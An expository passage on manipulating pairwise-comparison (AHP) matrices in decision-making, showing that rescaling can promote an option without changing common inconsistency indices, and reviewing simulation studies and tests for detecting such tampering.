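Any stated preference stronger than this factor keeps its direction. In the example with A and B, $T$ is 4 and the factor is 2.3, so the stated preference of 2 was not guaranteed to keep its direction. Koczkodaj's limit of 1/3 corresponds to a $T$ of 1.5, which keeps the factor below 1.5 for any number of options, so every stated preference of 2 or more keeps its direction. On Saaty's scale, that covers every preference the expert can state. The guarantee is about the expert's answers, so it holds equally for the four bids and for the version in which the expert credited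 B with twice its worth.

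## Deciding whether a low score rules out tampering

The expert who doubled B's worth in every comparison may have done so unwittingly or on purpose, and the scores are the same either way. A tamperer can get a low score for any ranking, and the proofs take a few lines of algebra.

### A perfect score is available for every ranking

A tamperer can work backward from the desired result by choosing weights that put the promoted option on top, then setting every comparison to the ratio $w_i/w_j$. Such a matrix is always consistent, as the opening section showed. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* points out that this works for any values, even random ones.

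Brunelli and Fedrizzi's first axiom requires an index to give all consistent matrices the same score, and Obata and Shiraishi fix that score at zero. The invented matrix therefore scores zero on every such index, just as a truthful and perfectly careful expert's matrix would. Switching to another index doesn't help, because a function that scored some consistent matrices worse than others would no longer measure inconsistency.

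The 1 to 9 scale limits the weights a tamperer can use, but the tamperer can still make any option win. In a perfectly consistent matrix for four options with no ties, and with the smallest weight set to 1, each larger weight must be a whole multiple of the one below it and at most 9. The weights must therefore be 1, 2, 4 and 8. They can be assigned to the options in 24 ways, so the scale allows exactly one perfectly consistent matrix for each strict ranking.

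With five or more options, a perfectly consistent matrix on the scale must contain a tie, because five untied options would need a top weight at least 16 times the lowest, which is off the scale. The tie need not involve the winner, so a tamperer can rate the promoted option 3 times as high as each of the others, rate the others as equal, and get an inconsistency index of zero with any number of options.

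### Any score can go with any weights

A score of exactly zero may look odd, so a tamperer may prefer a score that is typical of honest people. Rescaling provides one. Take an honest matrix with entries $a_{ij}$, choose a positive factor $f_i$ for each option, and let

$$b_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}.$$

The new table still obeys the reciprocal rule, because $b_{ij}b_{ji} = a_{ij}a_{ji} = 1$. In any triad the factors cancel:

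$$\frac{b_{ij}\,b_{jk}}{b_{ik}} = \frac{a_{ij}\,a_{jk}}{a_{ik}}\cdot\frac{(f_i/f_j)(f_j/f_k)}{f_i/f_k} = \frac{a_{ij}\,a_{jk}}{a_{ik}}.$$

Every triad therefore keeps its ratio $r$ of indirect to direct comparison. The Koczkodaj and Peláez-Lamata indices depend only on these ratios, and GCI is one third of the average of $(\ln r)^2$, so all three indices do not change.

CI needs one more line. Let $w$ be the eigenvector of the honest matrix, and let $v_i = f_i w_i$. Then

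$$\sum_j b_{ij} v_j = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}\,f_j w_j = f_i \sum_j a_{ij} w_j = \lambda_{\max}\, f_i w_i = \lambda_{\max}\, v_i.$$

So $\lambda_{\max}$ is also an eigenvalue of the new matrix, with an all-positive eigenvector. In a matrix of positive numbers, only the largest eigenvalue has such an eigenvector, so $\lambda_{\max}$ is still the largest and CI is unchanged. CR is unchanged too, since the random index depends only on the number of options.

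Rescaling does change the weights, multiplying each eigenvector weight by $f_i$, as the calculation shows. It does the same to the geometric-mean weights, because the product of row $i$ gains a factor of $f_i^{\,n}$ and a constant that is the same for every row. A tamperer can reach any target weights $u_i$ by setting $f_i = u_i/w_i$. Every attainable score, including the perfect score of zero, is therefore possible with every set of weights.

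Tampering in stages leaves no more trace than tampering all at once. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* notes that the consistent matrices form a group under entry-by-entry multiplication, so the product of two consistent matrices is also consistent. The table of factors $f_i/f_j$ is a consistent matrix, so two successive rescalings are equivalent to a single rescaling.

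Methods for locating a bad comparison don't help either. Rescaling doesn't change the error matrix, because that matrix holds only the remainders from the decomposition in the previous section. These methods will still flag the honest expert's mistakes, in the same cells as before.

### Bid D wins the contract

In the matrix of the four bids, if only D, the honest expert's last choice, gets a factor of 10, the three answers about D become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and D moves from last place to first.

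These are not whole numbers or their reciprocals, so they would look out of place on a form that uses Saaty's scale. Rounding them gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5. A factor of 12 gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which need no rounding. The last column of the table shows the result when a careless tamperer changes only the comparison of A with D, from 6 to the lowest value on the scale.

| | Honest | D times 10 | D times 10, rounded | D times 12 | Only A–D changed |
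|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against D | 6 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| B against D | 4 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| C against D | 2 | 0.2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 2 |
| Weight of A | 0.505 | 0.305 | 0.285 | 0.280 | 0.231 |
| Weight of B | 0.300 | 0.181 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.372 |
| Weight of C | 0.122 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.152 |
| Weight of D | 0.073 | 0.440 | 0.472 | 0.485 | 0.245 |
| CI | 0.0103 | 0.0103 | 0.0170 | 0.0103 | 0.982 |
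| CR | 0.0117 | 0.0117 | 0.0193 | 0.0117 | 1.11 |
| GCI | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.068 | 0.041 | 3.08 |
| Peláez-Lamata | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.125 | 35.1 |
| Koczkodaj | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.986 |

The careless change fails on every index. Its CR of 1.11 means the matrix is more inconsistent than the average matrix filled in at random. The change also doesn't achieve its purpose, since D rises only to second place and the contract goes to B.

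Rounding to the scale makes the tampered matrix less consistent. CR rises from 0.0117 to 0.0193, still less than a fifth of Saaty's limit, but the Koczkodaj index rises to 0.444, above the strict limit of 1/3. However, an honest expert whose views don't fall on the scale also has to round, so a rise of this size is not a sign of tampering.

Only three sets of answers about D, besides the honest ones, stay on the scale and keep every triad's ratio: 9, 6 and 3; 3, 2 and 1; and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Only the last puts D first. A tamperer who wants the score unchanged may therefore have to promote an option further than they would like, though accepting a slightly higher score gives them many more choices.

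### Indices that do react

Some indices don't depend on the triads alone, and these change when someone rescales a matrix. Brunelli and Fedrizzi define three of them. The harmonic index uses column sums. Golden and Wang's index divides each column by its sum and then averages the gaps between the entries and the weights. The third is Barzilai's relative error. The table gives their values for the four bids, including a version with D promoted by a factor of 100, which Saaty's scale would not allow.

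| Index | Honest | D times 10 | D times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic index | 0.0077 | 0.0074 | 0.0005 |
| Golden and Wang's index | 0.094 | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| Relative error | 0.0134 | 0.0169 | 0.0033 |

With a factor of 10, the changes are small and differ in direction. A checker couldn't use them anyway, because the checker sees only one column of this table and has no untampered matrix to compare it with.

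The last column is worse. All three indices fall toward zero as the tamperer promotes D more heavily, so the rescaling makes the matrix look more consistent. The harmonic index falls because the entries in D's column shrink until the column sums to almost 1, while the other three column sums grow without limit. The harmonic mean of the four sums then approaches 4, its value for a consistent matrix. The relative error falls because the squared remainders stay the same while the answers they are divided by become more extreme.

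### The smallest change that produces a tie

A tamperer might not know this algebra and might simply want to alter the answers as little as possible. Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2024) worked out the smallest alteration in *Almost optimal manipulation of pairwise comparisons of alternatives*. They take the logarithms of all answers, use geometric-mean weights, and measure an alteration's size by the sum of the squared changes.

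The problem is to find the smallest change that makes two options tie, because there is no smallest change that reverses their order. Any change that puts the second option ahead can be made slightly smaller and still do so. Once the options tie, a tiny change to their direct comparison decides the order.

Their theorem is that the nearest matrix with a tie leaves the logarithmic weights of all the other options alone and gives both tied options the average of their former values. In their example, five options have logarithmic weights of 0.2, 1.2, −1.8, −3.4 and 3.8, before any scaling to a common sum. The second and third options are to tie, so both move to −0.3. Seven of the ten comparisons change:

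| Comparison (logarithm) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 against 4 | 5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 against 5 | −6 | −7.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 against 1 | −2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 against 4 | 4 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| 3 against 5 | −9 | −7.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

This is a rescaling. Option 2 has a factor of $e^{-1.5}$, about 0.22, and option 3 has a factor of $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5. Both factors apply to their direct comparison, so its logarithm changes by 3. The contradictions in all ten triads are unchanged. In the triad of options 1, 2 and 3, for instance, the logarithm of the indirect comparison is 5 less than that of the direct one both before and after. GCI is 19.6 in both matrices, which is far above any threshold because the example is meant to illustrate the arithmetic, not to be a realistic set of answers.

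The example reflects a general pattern. Two options tie when the logarithms in their rows have the same total. If the first option is ahead, raising the logarithm of one of its comparisons with a third option by 1 widens the gap between the totals by 1, and raising one of the second option's narrows it by 1. Raising the logarithm of the direct comparison by 1 widens the gap by 2, because it adds 1 to the first total and takes 1 from the second. The smallest change that closes the gap, measured by the sum of squared changes in the logarithms, adjusts each logarithm in proportion to its effect on the gap. The logarithms of the first option's comparisons with other options therefore all fall by the same amount, the second option's all rise by that amount, and the direct comparison's falls by twice as much. Dividing the first option's worth by some factor and multiplying the second's by the same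 factor produces exactly these changes.

So the smallest change that produces a tie is always a rescaling, and it never changes CI, CR, GCI, the Koczkodaj index or the Peláez-Lamata index. Someone who only tries to keep the alterations small will leave these scores unchanged without having to aim for that.

"Small" here describes the size of the changes, not their number. In an earlier version of the paper, *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives*, Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst (2023) count up to $4n-6$ changed cells in the full table, which is $2n-3$ comparisons. For four options, that is five of the six answers. Changing only the direct comparison between A and D can also tie them, but the 6 must become 1/8, which is 48 times too low and puts CR above 1. For a grafter who pays a fixed price per altered comparison, the cheapest alteration is therefore the easiest to notice.

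The earlier version also argues that a smaller difference between the correct matrix and the altered one makes detection less likely. That holds if the checker has some independent idea of the correct matrix, but not if the checker has only the score, because rescaling by 1.1 and rescaling by 12 both leave the score unchanged.

A tie with the leader may not be enough to win. In the matrix of the four bids, the smallest change that ties D with A lowers A so much that B takes first place. *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method* (Szybowski, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2024) studies series of such ties that end with the promoted option level with the leader. One example starts with a perfectly consistent matrix with logarithmic weights of 3, 2, 1 and −6, and raises the last option to share first place. One of the paper's two procedures reverses the order of the other three options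 along the way, and the other keeps it. The final matrix is perfectly consistent in both cases because rescaling preserves consistency. The paper concludes that attempts to detect such changes from inconsistency alone "may be ineffective". For the five main indices, the proofs show that the scores before and after are identical, so these indices cannot detect the changes.

They also ran both procedures on 102,500 simulated matrices with five to nine options and many levels of inconsistency. The average number of steps showed no evident relation to CI, so a matrix with a low score was no harder to tamper with than one with a high score.

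The distance between the weights does matter. The 2024 paper on ties proposes a Ranking Stability Index, which takes the smallest gap between the logarithmic totals of any two rows and divides it by twice the largest logarithm the scale allows. It is 0 when two options tie and 1 when the options are as evenly spread as the scale permits. It is 0.47 for the four bids and for any other matrix with the same weights, however inconsistent. A checker can use it to see how little tampering would have been needed, but not to tell whether any took place.

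### How a low score shifts the odds

No formula can show from the table alone whether someone tampered with it, because a formula gives the same result for the same table, whoever filled it in and for whatever reason. The table in which D beats A 2 to 1, B 3 to 1 and C 6 to 1 could also come from an honest expert who thinks D is the best bid and makes small mistakes in the other comparisons.

A score can still be evidence, in the way that an alibi from a friend is evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength:

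$$\frac{P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{tampered})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{tampered})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{honest})}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which tampered matrices get this score divided by the rate at which honest ones do. A score could rule out tampering only if this ratio were zero, meaning that no tampered matrix ever gets that score, but the proofs show that tampered matrices can get every score that honest ones get.

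Some invented rates show how the ratio works. Suppose that, before looking at the score, a checker puts the chance of tampering at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and that 80 per cent of honest matrices pass the threshold but only 20 per cent of tampered ones do, because most tamperers are careless. A pass then multiplies the odds by a quarter, and the chance of tampering falls to about 3 per cent. If half of the tamperers rescale, and so pass as often as honest people, the pass rate for tampered matrices rises to 50 per cent and the chance falls only to 6.5 per cent. If all of them rescale, it stays at 10 per cent.

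A fail does not prove tampering either. Under the first set of rates, it raises the chance of tampering from 10 to 31 per cent, so honest inconsistency is still the more likely explanation. Simulations like those of Strada and Kułakowski can replace these invented rates with estimates for particular ways of tampering.

The ratio also depends on the index and the number of options. As in the case of the single 9, a crude alteration that fails on CR in a small matrix can pass in a larger one, while the Koczkodaj index stays the same. A pass on CR is therefore weaker evidence against such an alteration when the matrix is large.

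Kułakowski and colleagues accept that an expert can be "perfectly consistent and completely dishonest", but they expect this to be rare because the expert has many options to compare, has little time, gets the questions in random order, and can't study the options beforehand. They argue that insincere answers given under these conditions should be less consistent than average.

This argument about the likelihood ratio depends on conditions that many real questionnaires don't meet. An expert who fills in a spreadsheet at home, with the whole table in view and a week to return it, can easily keep false answers consistent. With four options, promoting one means adjusting only three answers. Even when the conditions hold, the threshold may be too loose to catch tampering. In the illustration given with the argument, two invented experts lobby for the second of four options, and both matrices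 pass with a CR of about 0.06.

### When the score is too good

Although a low score is weak evidence of honesty, a score of zero (perfect consistency) may be evidence of tampering. In the Budapest experiment, only 5 of the 454 student matrices, about 1 per cent, were perfectly consistent. If 30 per cent of tamperers work backwards from chosen weights and hand in a perfect matrix, a zero is 27 times as common among tampered matrices as among honest ones. Seeing a zero would then raise a 5 per cent probability of tampering to 59 per cent.

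That calculation assumes that the expert really answered every question and that nobody touched the answers afterwards. Often one of these is false, for innocent reasons:

- The expert may have made only the $n-1$ comparisons needed to fix the weights, which leaves no surplus answers to contradict them.
- The analyst may have replaced the original with a consistent matrix close to it. *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* describes the search for such a matrix, one that differs "as little as possible" from the expert's, as the aim of the theory. If only the replacement survives in the file, its score is zero.
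- The entries may be ratios of measured quantities, such as prices or distances, which are consistent by construction.

If a fifth of honest matrices reach the checker in one of these ways, about 21 per cent of honest matrices score zero. The ratio then drops from 27 to 1.4, and a 5 per cent suspicion of tampering rises only to 7 per cent. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of tampering until the checker knows how the matrix was produced.

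A matrix with five different weights can't be perfectly consistent if all its entries are on the 1 to 9 scale, as the doubling argument showed. If such a matrix scores zero and the questionnaire offered only that scale, someone, possibly the analyst, calculated at least some of the entries. The checker should ask for the expert's original answers, the order of the questions and a record of any later changes.

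## Measuring what tampering does to the score

A tamperer who understands rescaling can leave all the common indices unchanged. Others may take shortcuts or stop as soon as the promoted option is ahead, which could change the score. Researchers at the AGH University in Kraków have run most of the simulations that test this, by altering matrices and recording the index before and after.

### A false matrix that scores better than the honest one

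Strada and Kułakowski simulate a tamperer who wants one option to overtake a particular rival. They circulated the study in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2025. The tamperer pays for each altered comparison, and so tries to alter few of them while keeping CI at 0.1 or less. Strada and Kułakowski wrote two procedures for this.

The row procedure alters only answers about the promoted option. It starts with the direct comparison between that option and its rival, and replaces each answer with the rival's answer against the same option, multiplied by a factor above 1. The matrix procedure can alter any answer. It takes the honest weights, raises the promoted option's weight above the rival's, and works out the comparisons that the new weights imply. It then replaces the original answers with these comparisons one at a time, beginning with the answer furthest from its replacement. Both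 procedures stop once the promoted option is ahead.

In the study's worked example, the honest matrix ranks option 2 first and option 3 last out of four, and the tamperer wants option 3 to overtake option 2. The factor is 1.2. The study reports the weights and CI, and the other indices can be calculated from its matrices.

| | Honest | Row procedure | Matrix procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered comparisons | 0 | 3 | 4 |
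| Weight of option 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Weight of option 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Weight of option 3 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Weight of option 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| CI | 0.142 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| CR | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| GCI | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Peláez-Lamata | 1.98 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Koczkodaj | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The honest matrix fails Saaty's limit, the GCI limit and Koczkodaj's limit. The matrix procedure's output passes all three, and the row procedure's output fails only Koczkodaj's. An analyst applying Saaty's rule would reject the honest matrix and accept either false one.

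The triads show why. For each one, the table gives $t$, the factor by which the direct and indirect comparisons differ.

| Triad | Honest | Row procedure | Matrix procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6.21 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 1.44 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1.73 | 2.81 | 1.45 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3.83 | 1 | 1.01 |

The false answers agree with one another because the tamperer calculates them from a single source, whereas an honest expert makes a separate error in each answer. The row procedure makes option 3 a copy of option 2 with 1.2 times the worth. The two triads that contain both options become perfectly consistent, and the triad of 1, 3 and 4 becomes exactly as inconsistent as the triad of 1, 2 and 4. The matrix procedure goes further, because it takes four of the six answers from one set of weights and leaves only two honest answers that can disagree with them.

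The same argument works for any number of options if the tamperer replaces every answer about the promoted option. The $n-2$ triads that contain both the promoted option and the rival become consistent. Every other triad with the promoted option inherits the contradiction of the matching triad with the rival, and the rest don't change. If the honest errors are independent and equally large, the expected GCI therefore shrinks by the factor

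$$1 - \frac{6}{n(n-1)}.$$

That is 0.5 for four options and 0.92 for nine, so copying a rival's answers improves the average score noticeably in a small matrix and hardly at all in a large one.

Unfinished tampering can raise CI. In the example, the row procedure first alters only the direct comparison, which raises CI from 0.142 to 0.448. CI is still 0.378 after the second alteration, and option 3 is behind option 2 at both stages. The third alteration puts option 3 ahead and lowers CI to 0.045. With the matrix procedure, CI goes from 0.142 to 0.240, 0.075, 0.035 and 0.006 over four alterations. The fourth is needed only because the example uses eigenvector weights, which leave option 3 just behind after three, at 0.336 against 0.343. The geometric mean method would already put it ahead, at 0.343 against 0.339.

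Consistency software can also improve a tamperer's score. Oletsky's *On Constructing Adjustable Procedures for Enhancing Consistency of Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) describes an expert who wants option 2 to win but doesn't want to say openly that it beats option 1. The expert says that option 1 is one step better than options 2 and 3, and that option 2 is four steps better than option 3. If each step multiplies the preference by 1.2, the weights are 0.368, 0.391 and 0.241, so option 2 wins. CI is 0.030, and CR is between 0.05 and 0.06 depending on the random index, which is below Saaty's limit of 0.1.

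Oletsky then applies an automatic procedure that makes the answers more consistent. One round lowers CI to about 0.002, and six rounds bring it practically to zero, without changing the weights. The procedure also introduces a direct comparison in which option 2 beats option 1, a statement the expert was careful not to make. If the file keeps only the repaired matrix, the checker cannot see that the expert's direct answer contradicted the ranking.

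The size of a step matters here too. If one step means a factor of 2, the same verbal answers give a CI of 0.458 and fail by a wide margin, though option 2 still ranks first.

### How often the simulated tamperers pass

To see how typical their example is, Strada and Kułakowski ran both procedures on random matrices. They drew weights, computed the ratios, multiplied each ratio by a random factor, and kept the matrix if it was consistent enough to pass. They collected 1,000 matrices for each CI interval of width 0.005. They counted a run as a success if the altered matrix had the desired order and a CI of at most 0.1.

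The paper presents the success rates as curves and describes them in words. The matrix procedure succeeded almost every time, and the number of options made little difference. The row procedure succeeded less often, especially when the matrices were larger or more inconsistent at the start. The results were similar for eigenvector and geometric-mean weights.

According to the text, the row procedure's success drops visibly when the starting inconsistency is above 0.8. The 0.8 is probably a misprint for 0.08. The study kept only matrices with a CR under 0.1, which for nine options means a CI below about 0.145, so no starting matrix could have had a CI of 0.8.

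The study counts an answer and its reciprocal as two altered entries, so its totals of 6 and 8 for the four-option example correspond to three and four comparisons. On average, the matrix procedure altered fewer entries than the row procedure as long as the starting CI was at most 0.15, although it altered more in the example. The matrix procedure can change all $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, while the row procedure can change at most $n-1$.

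The evidence is mixed on whether a bigger jump in the ranking is harder to hide. In one set of runs, the matrix procedure succeeded more often when the two options were further apart. In another, with seven options, the distance made no difference, which Strada and Kułakowski call somewhat surprising. A longer jump forces the procedure to replace more honest answers with calculated ones, which makes the matrix more consistent and may offset the expected difficulty of hiding a bigger change.

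Their success criterion differs slightly from Saaty's rule. A CI of 0.1 corresponds to a CR of 0.113 for four options, 0.075 for seven and 0.069 for nine, so some of the larger matrices they count as failures would pass Saaty's rule.

### What the price per comparison does

The row procedure probably fails in large matrices because it favors altering few comparisons. It tries several factors, keeps the version with the fewest altered comparisons, and uses CI only to break ties. To see the effect of altering fewer comparisons, suppose a perfectly consistent matrix for seven options gives the rival 3 times the weight of the promoted option. The tamperer alters $k$ of the six comparisons that involve the promoted option, always including the one with the rival, and inflates each by the same factor $g$.

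With geometric-mean weights, the two options tie when $g = 3^{7/(k+1)}$. Every triad made up of the promoted option, one altered opponent and one unaltered opponent is then inconsistent by the factor $g$. There are $k(6-k)$ such triads, and the equation that gave CI for the single 9 among equals becomes

$$\lambda^2(\lambda - 7) = k(6-k)\left(g + \frac1g - 2\right).$$

| Altered comparisons | Each is too high by a factor of | Inconsistent triads (of 35) | CI | CR |
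|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.8 | 5 | 0.415 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 8 | 0.215 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 8 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tamperer who alters fewer answers has to change each one more, which makes them inconsistent with the unaltered answers. A single alteration isn't possible on Saaty's scale, which stops at 9, because the promoted option would have to beat the rival by 15.6. Three alterations would count as a failure in the study but would pass on CR. Six alterations are a rescaling, which doesn't change CR.

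A tamperer who starts from a matrix with a passing score can therefore always keep a passing score by altering all $n-1$ comparisons that involve the promoted option, provided that the new answers fit on the scale. The row procedure alters at most $n-1$ comparisons, and its failures come from altering fewer. Its success rate therefore understates what a better-informed tamperer could achieve with at most a few more alterations.

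These results supply one of the rates assumed in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. If nearly every matrix altered by the matrix procedure passes, a pass is no evidence against this kind of tampering. It could even be slight evidence for it, because honest people often fail. Students in Budapest who compared six summer houses had an average CR above 0.1. If half of the honest experts on such a question pass and all the tamperers do, a pass doubles the odds of tampering, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

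### Distance from the honest matrix

In a simulation, unlike in practice, the researcher has both the honest matrix and the false one and can measure the distance between them. *Detection of Decision-Making Manipulation in the Pairwise Comparison Method* describes such measurements for three kinds of tampering. In the "advanced" kind, the tamperer copies the top-ranked option's answers to the promoted option, multiplied by a random factor between 1.1 and 5, and stops as soon as the promoted option is ahead. For matrices with nine options, two measures of the distance from the honest matrix had a weak positive correlation with CI, so matrices that had been altered more tended to be more inconsistent.

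The study concludes that a checker can catch some cases of this tampering by watching CI. But the checker sees only the CI, not the distance, and a weak correlation makes CI a poor predictor of the distance. If the coefficient were 0.3, for example, differences in distance would account for 9 per cent of the variation in CI.

The seven-option table suggests why the correlation is positive but weak. Inconsistency comes from the boundary between altered and unaltered answers, and a larger alteration increases inconsistency only while that boundary exists. One example has nine options, a consistent matrix, and altered answers that are six times too high. Saaty's incompatibility index, one of the two distance measures, multiplies each entry in one matrix by the mirror entry in the other and averages the products. It is 1 when the two matrices are identical.

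| Altered comparisons | Distance from the honest matrix | CI | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.21 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix further from the truth has the perfect score. Checking CI therefore catches a tamperer who makes large changes and stops halfway but misses one who finishes. Even the half-finished matrix in this table passes Saaty's rule, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also reject more honest matrices. In the study, the simulated honest experts multiply each true ratio by a random number between 0.5 and 2, giving an average CR between 0.04 and 0.05 for nine options. A threshold of 0.06 would be only a little above that average.

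### How much stands in the tamperer's way

Another approach is to ask, before any tampering, how hard a ranking would be to overturn. The Ranking Stability Index described in the previous section considers only the closest pair of options. Szybowski and colleagues, in their study of how to make an option the leader, take all the pairs into account with an Average Ranking Stability Index:

$$ARSI = \frac{2}{n(n-1)^2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|T_i - T_j|}{2M}.$$

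Here $T_i$ is the sum of the logarithms in row $i$, and $M$ is the largest logarithm the scale allows, which is $\ln 9$ on Saaty's scale. The index is 0.34 for the four bids.

The index's stated range is 0 to 1, but it can't reach 1 with three or more options. The sum is largest when every option beats every option ranked below it by the maximum, which gives an index of $(n+1)/(3(n-1))$ for $n$ options. This limit is 0.56 for four options and 0.42 for nine, so the four bids score more than half of what is possible.

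Because $T_i$ is $n$ times the logarithm of option $i$'s geometric mean, the index is the average gap between the logarithms of the weights, multiplied by $n/(2M(n-1))$. Like the Ranking Stability Index, it is unaffected by the contradictions in the matrix and can't be used to distinguish a false ranking from a true one. When the tamperer multiplies D's worth by 12 in the four-bid example, the index is 0.32, close to the 0.34 for the honest matrix, and CR is unchanged.

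To relate the index to tampering, Szybowski and colleagues used the 102,500 simulated matrices from the previous section, built from 2,500 sets of weights with 41 levels of random error each. The greedy procedure ties the promoted option with the current leader at each step, and the stepwise one ties it with the option directly above it. They ran each procedure twice on every matrix, once to promote the last-numbered option and once to promote the option with the lowest weight, for 410,000 runs in all.

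The average number of steps rose with the number of options, except in the stepwise procedure promoting the lowest-ranked option. The number of steps showed no evident relation to CI, because each step depends only on the current weights. Two matrices with the same weights need the same steps, whether their CR is 0 or 0.5. Inconsistency could affect the number of steps only indirectly, if larger random errors pushed the weights closer together or further apart.

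ARSI fell with every step, and they conclude that each manipulation makes the next one easier. The example from the previous section, with logarithmic weights of 3, 2, 1 and −6, shows how fast this happens. If the largest logarithm allowed is 9, which is the largest in the example, the greedy procedure gives these values:

| Step | Logarithmic weights | ARSI |
|---|---|---|
| Honest matrix | 3, 2, 1, −6 | 0.35 |
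| Last option tied with the first | −1.5, 2, 1, −1.5 | 0.16 |
| Then tied with the second | −1.5, 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Then tied with the third | −1.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.625 | 0.08 |

Every matrix in the table is perfectly consistent. The stepwise procedure ends at 0.16 because its final logarithmic weights (1.375, −0.25, −2.5 and 1.375) are more spread out. A checker who receives only the last matrix can tell from the value of 0.08 that the ranking is fragile, but an honest expert who finds the options almost equal gets the same low value.

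Szybowski and colleagues also report that ARSI is higher for larger matrices. By the formula, it should fall slightly if the average gap between the logarithmic weights stays the same, because the factor $n/(n-1)$ drops from 1.25 at five options to 1.125 at nine. The simulation may have used a plain average of the pairs' indices, without the extra division by $n-1$, which would grow in proportion to $n$. Comparing values between matrices of different sizes therefore requires checking which formula produced them.

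In their earlier paper on ties, Szybowski and colleagues define an Ease of Manipulation Index that also depends only on the weights. It is the average change, on the logarithmic scale, in the cells that must change to tie two options. For two options whose logarithmic weights differ by $d$, it equals $d(n-1)/(2n-3)$, so a large value means that the tie requires large changes, despite the index's name. They give 1.785 for their five-option example, where $d$ is 3, but the correct value is 1.71. The discrepancy comes from an error in one cell of the altered matrix, which makes a change of 1.5 look like 2.5.

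### What simulated tamperers leave out

All these procedures start from the complete honest matrix. Strada and Kułakowski call knowing it a necessary condition for the attack. A real expert who decides to favour an option may never work out the honest answers, and has to invent false ones as the questions arrive. Such an expert might contradict earlier answers much more than a program that copies a row exactly. The simulations can't show how much more, because they don't include such an expert.

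The false answers are also unrealistically precise. In the four-option example, the tamperer gives answers such as 2.0605 and 3.7469, which are not on a nine-step scale. Strada and Kułakowski allow any real number between 1/9 and 9, and expect the procedures to extend easily to a discrete scale. Rounding would add some inconsistency, as it did when D won the contract. It would affect small matrices most, because each answer has few others to average it out.

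The honest matrices are also simulated. Their average CR in the detection study, 0.04 to 0.05, lies between the values for the two tasks in the Budapest experiment, where comparing eight options gave 0.014 for areas on a map and 0.126 for summer houses. The same tampering would stand out in the map answers but go unnoticed in the house answers. Strada and Kułakowski draw their true weights from between 1/15 and 15, so one option can outweigh another by a factor of up to 225, which an expert can't express on a scale that ends at 9. None of the simulated honest experts overrates an option by the same factor in every comparison, so we also can't tell from these studies how often an honest bias would be mistaken for bribery.

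The results also depend on the payment model. If the grafter simply pays for the outcome, the expert has no reason to stop halfway, and the row procedure no longer leaves a trace in large matrices.

Data from people answering dishonestly would settle some of this, but there is very little. In the detection study, participants compared vacation destinations and then, in a second survey, were asked to promote a chosen one. The study reports how well a neural network recognised the altered answers, but gives no inconsistency scores for the two surveys. Comparing those scores would give the most direct evidence of how much people contradict themselves when they try to promote an option.

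## Checking a single matrix for signs of tampering

An overall inconsistency score averages over the whole matrix, so it can miss signs that tampering leaves in one row or a few triads. Several researchers have therefore proposed tests that look for these signs directly. These tests catch some shortcuts that the common indices miss, but they also flag some honest experts.

### Dividing one row by another

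Strada and Kułakowski suggest a test for their row procedure, which copies a rival's answers to the promoted option and multiplies them by a constant. The checker divides one option's row by another's, entry by entry. If the same quotient above 1 appears repeatedly, someone may have promoted the first option by copying the second one's answers.

In their four-option example, the tamperer promotes option 3 over option 2 with a factor of 1.2. Dividing row 3 by row 2 gives:

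| Matrix | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| After the row procedure | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| After the matrix procedure | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

The repeated 0.31 in the honest matrix is not a coincidence. By the reciprocal rule,

$$\frac{a_{ik}}{a_{jk}} = a_{ik}\,a_{kj},$$

so each quotient is the indirect comparison of options $i$ and $j$ through option $k$. In columns $i$ and $j$ it is always the direct comparison $a_{ij}$. Every pair of rows therefore has at least two equal quotients, and only the other columns carry evidence. A match with the direct comparison there means that the triad of $i$, $j$ and $k$ is exactly consistent. Strada and Kułakowski add in a footnote that the test works only if the tamperer altered more than two answers in the row. With two altered answers, only one triad becomes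 consistent, and that can easily happen by chance.

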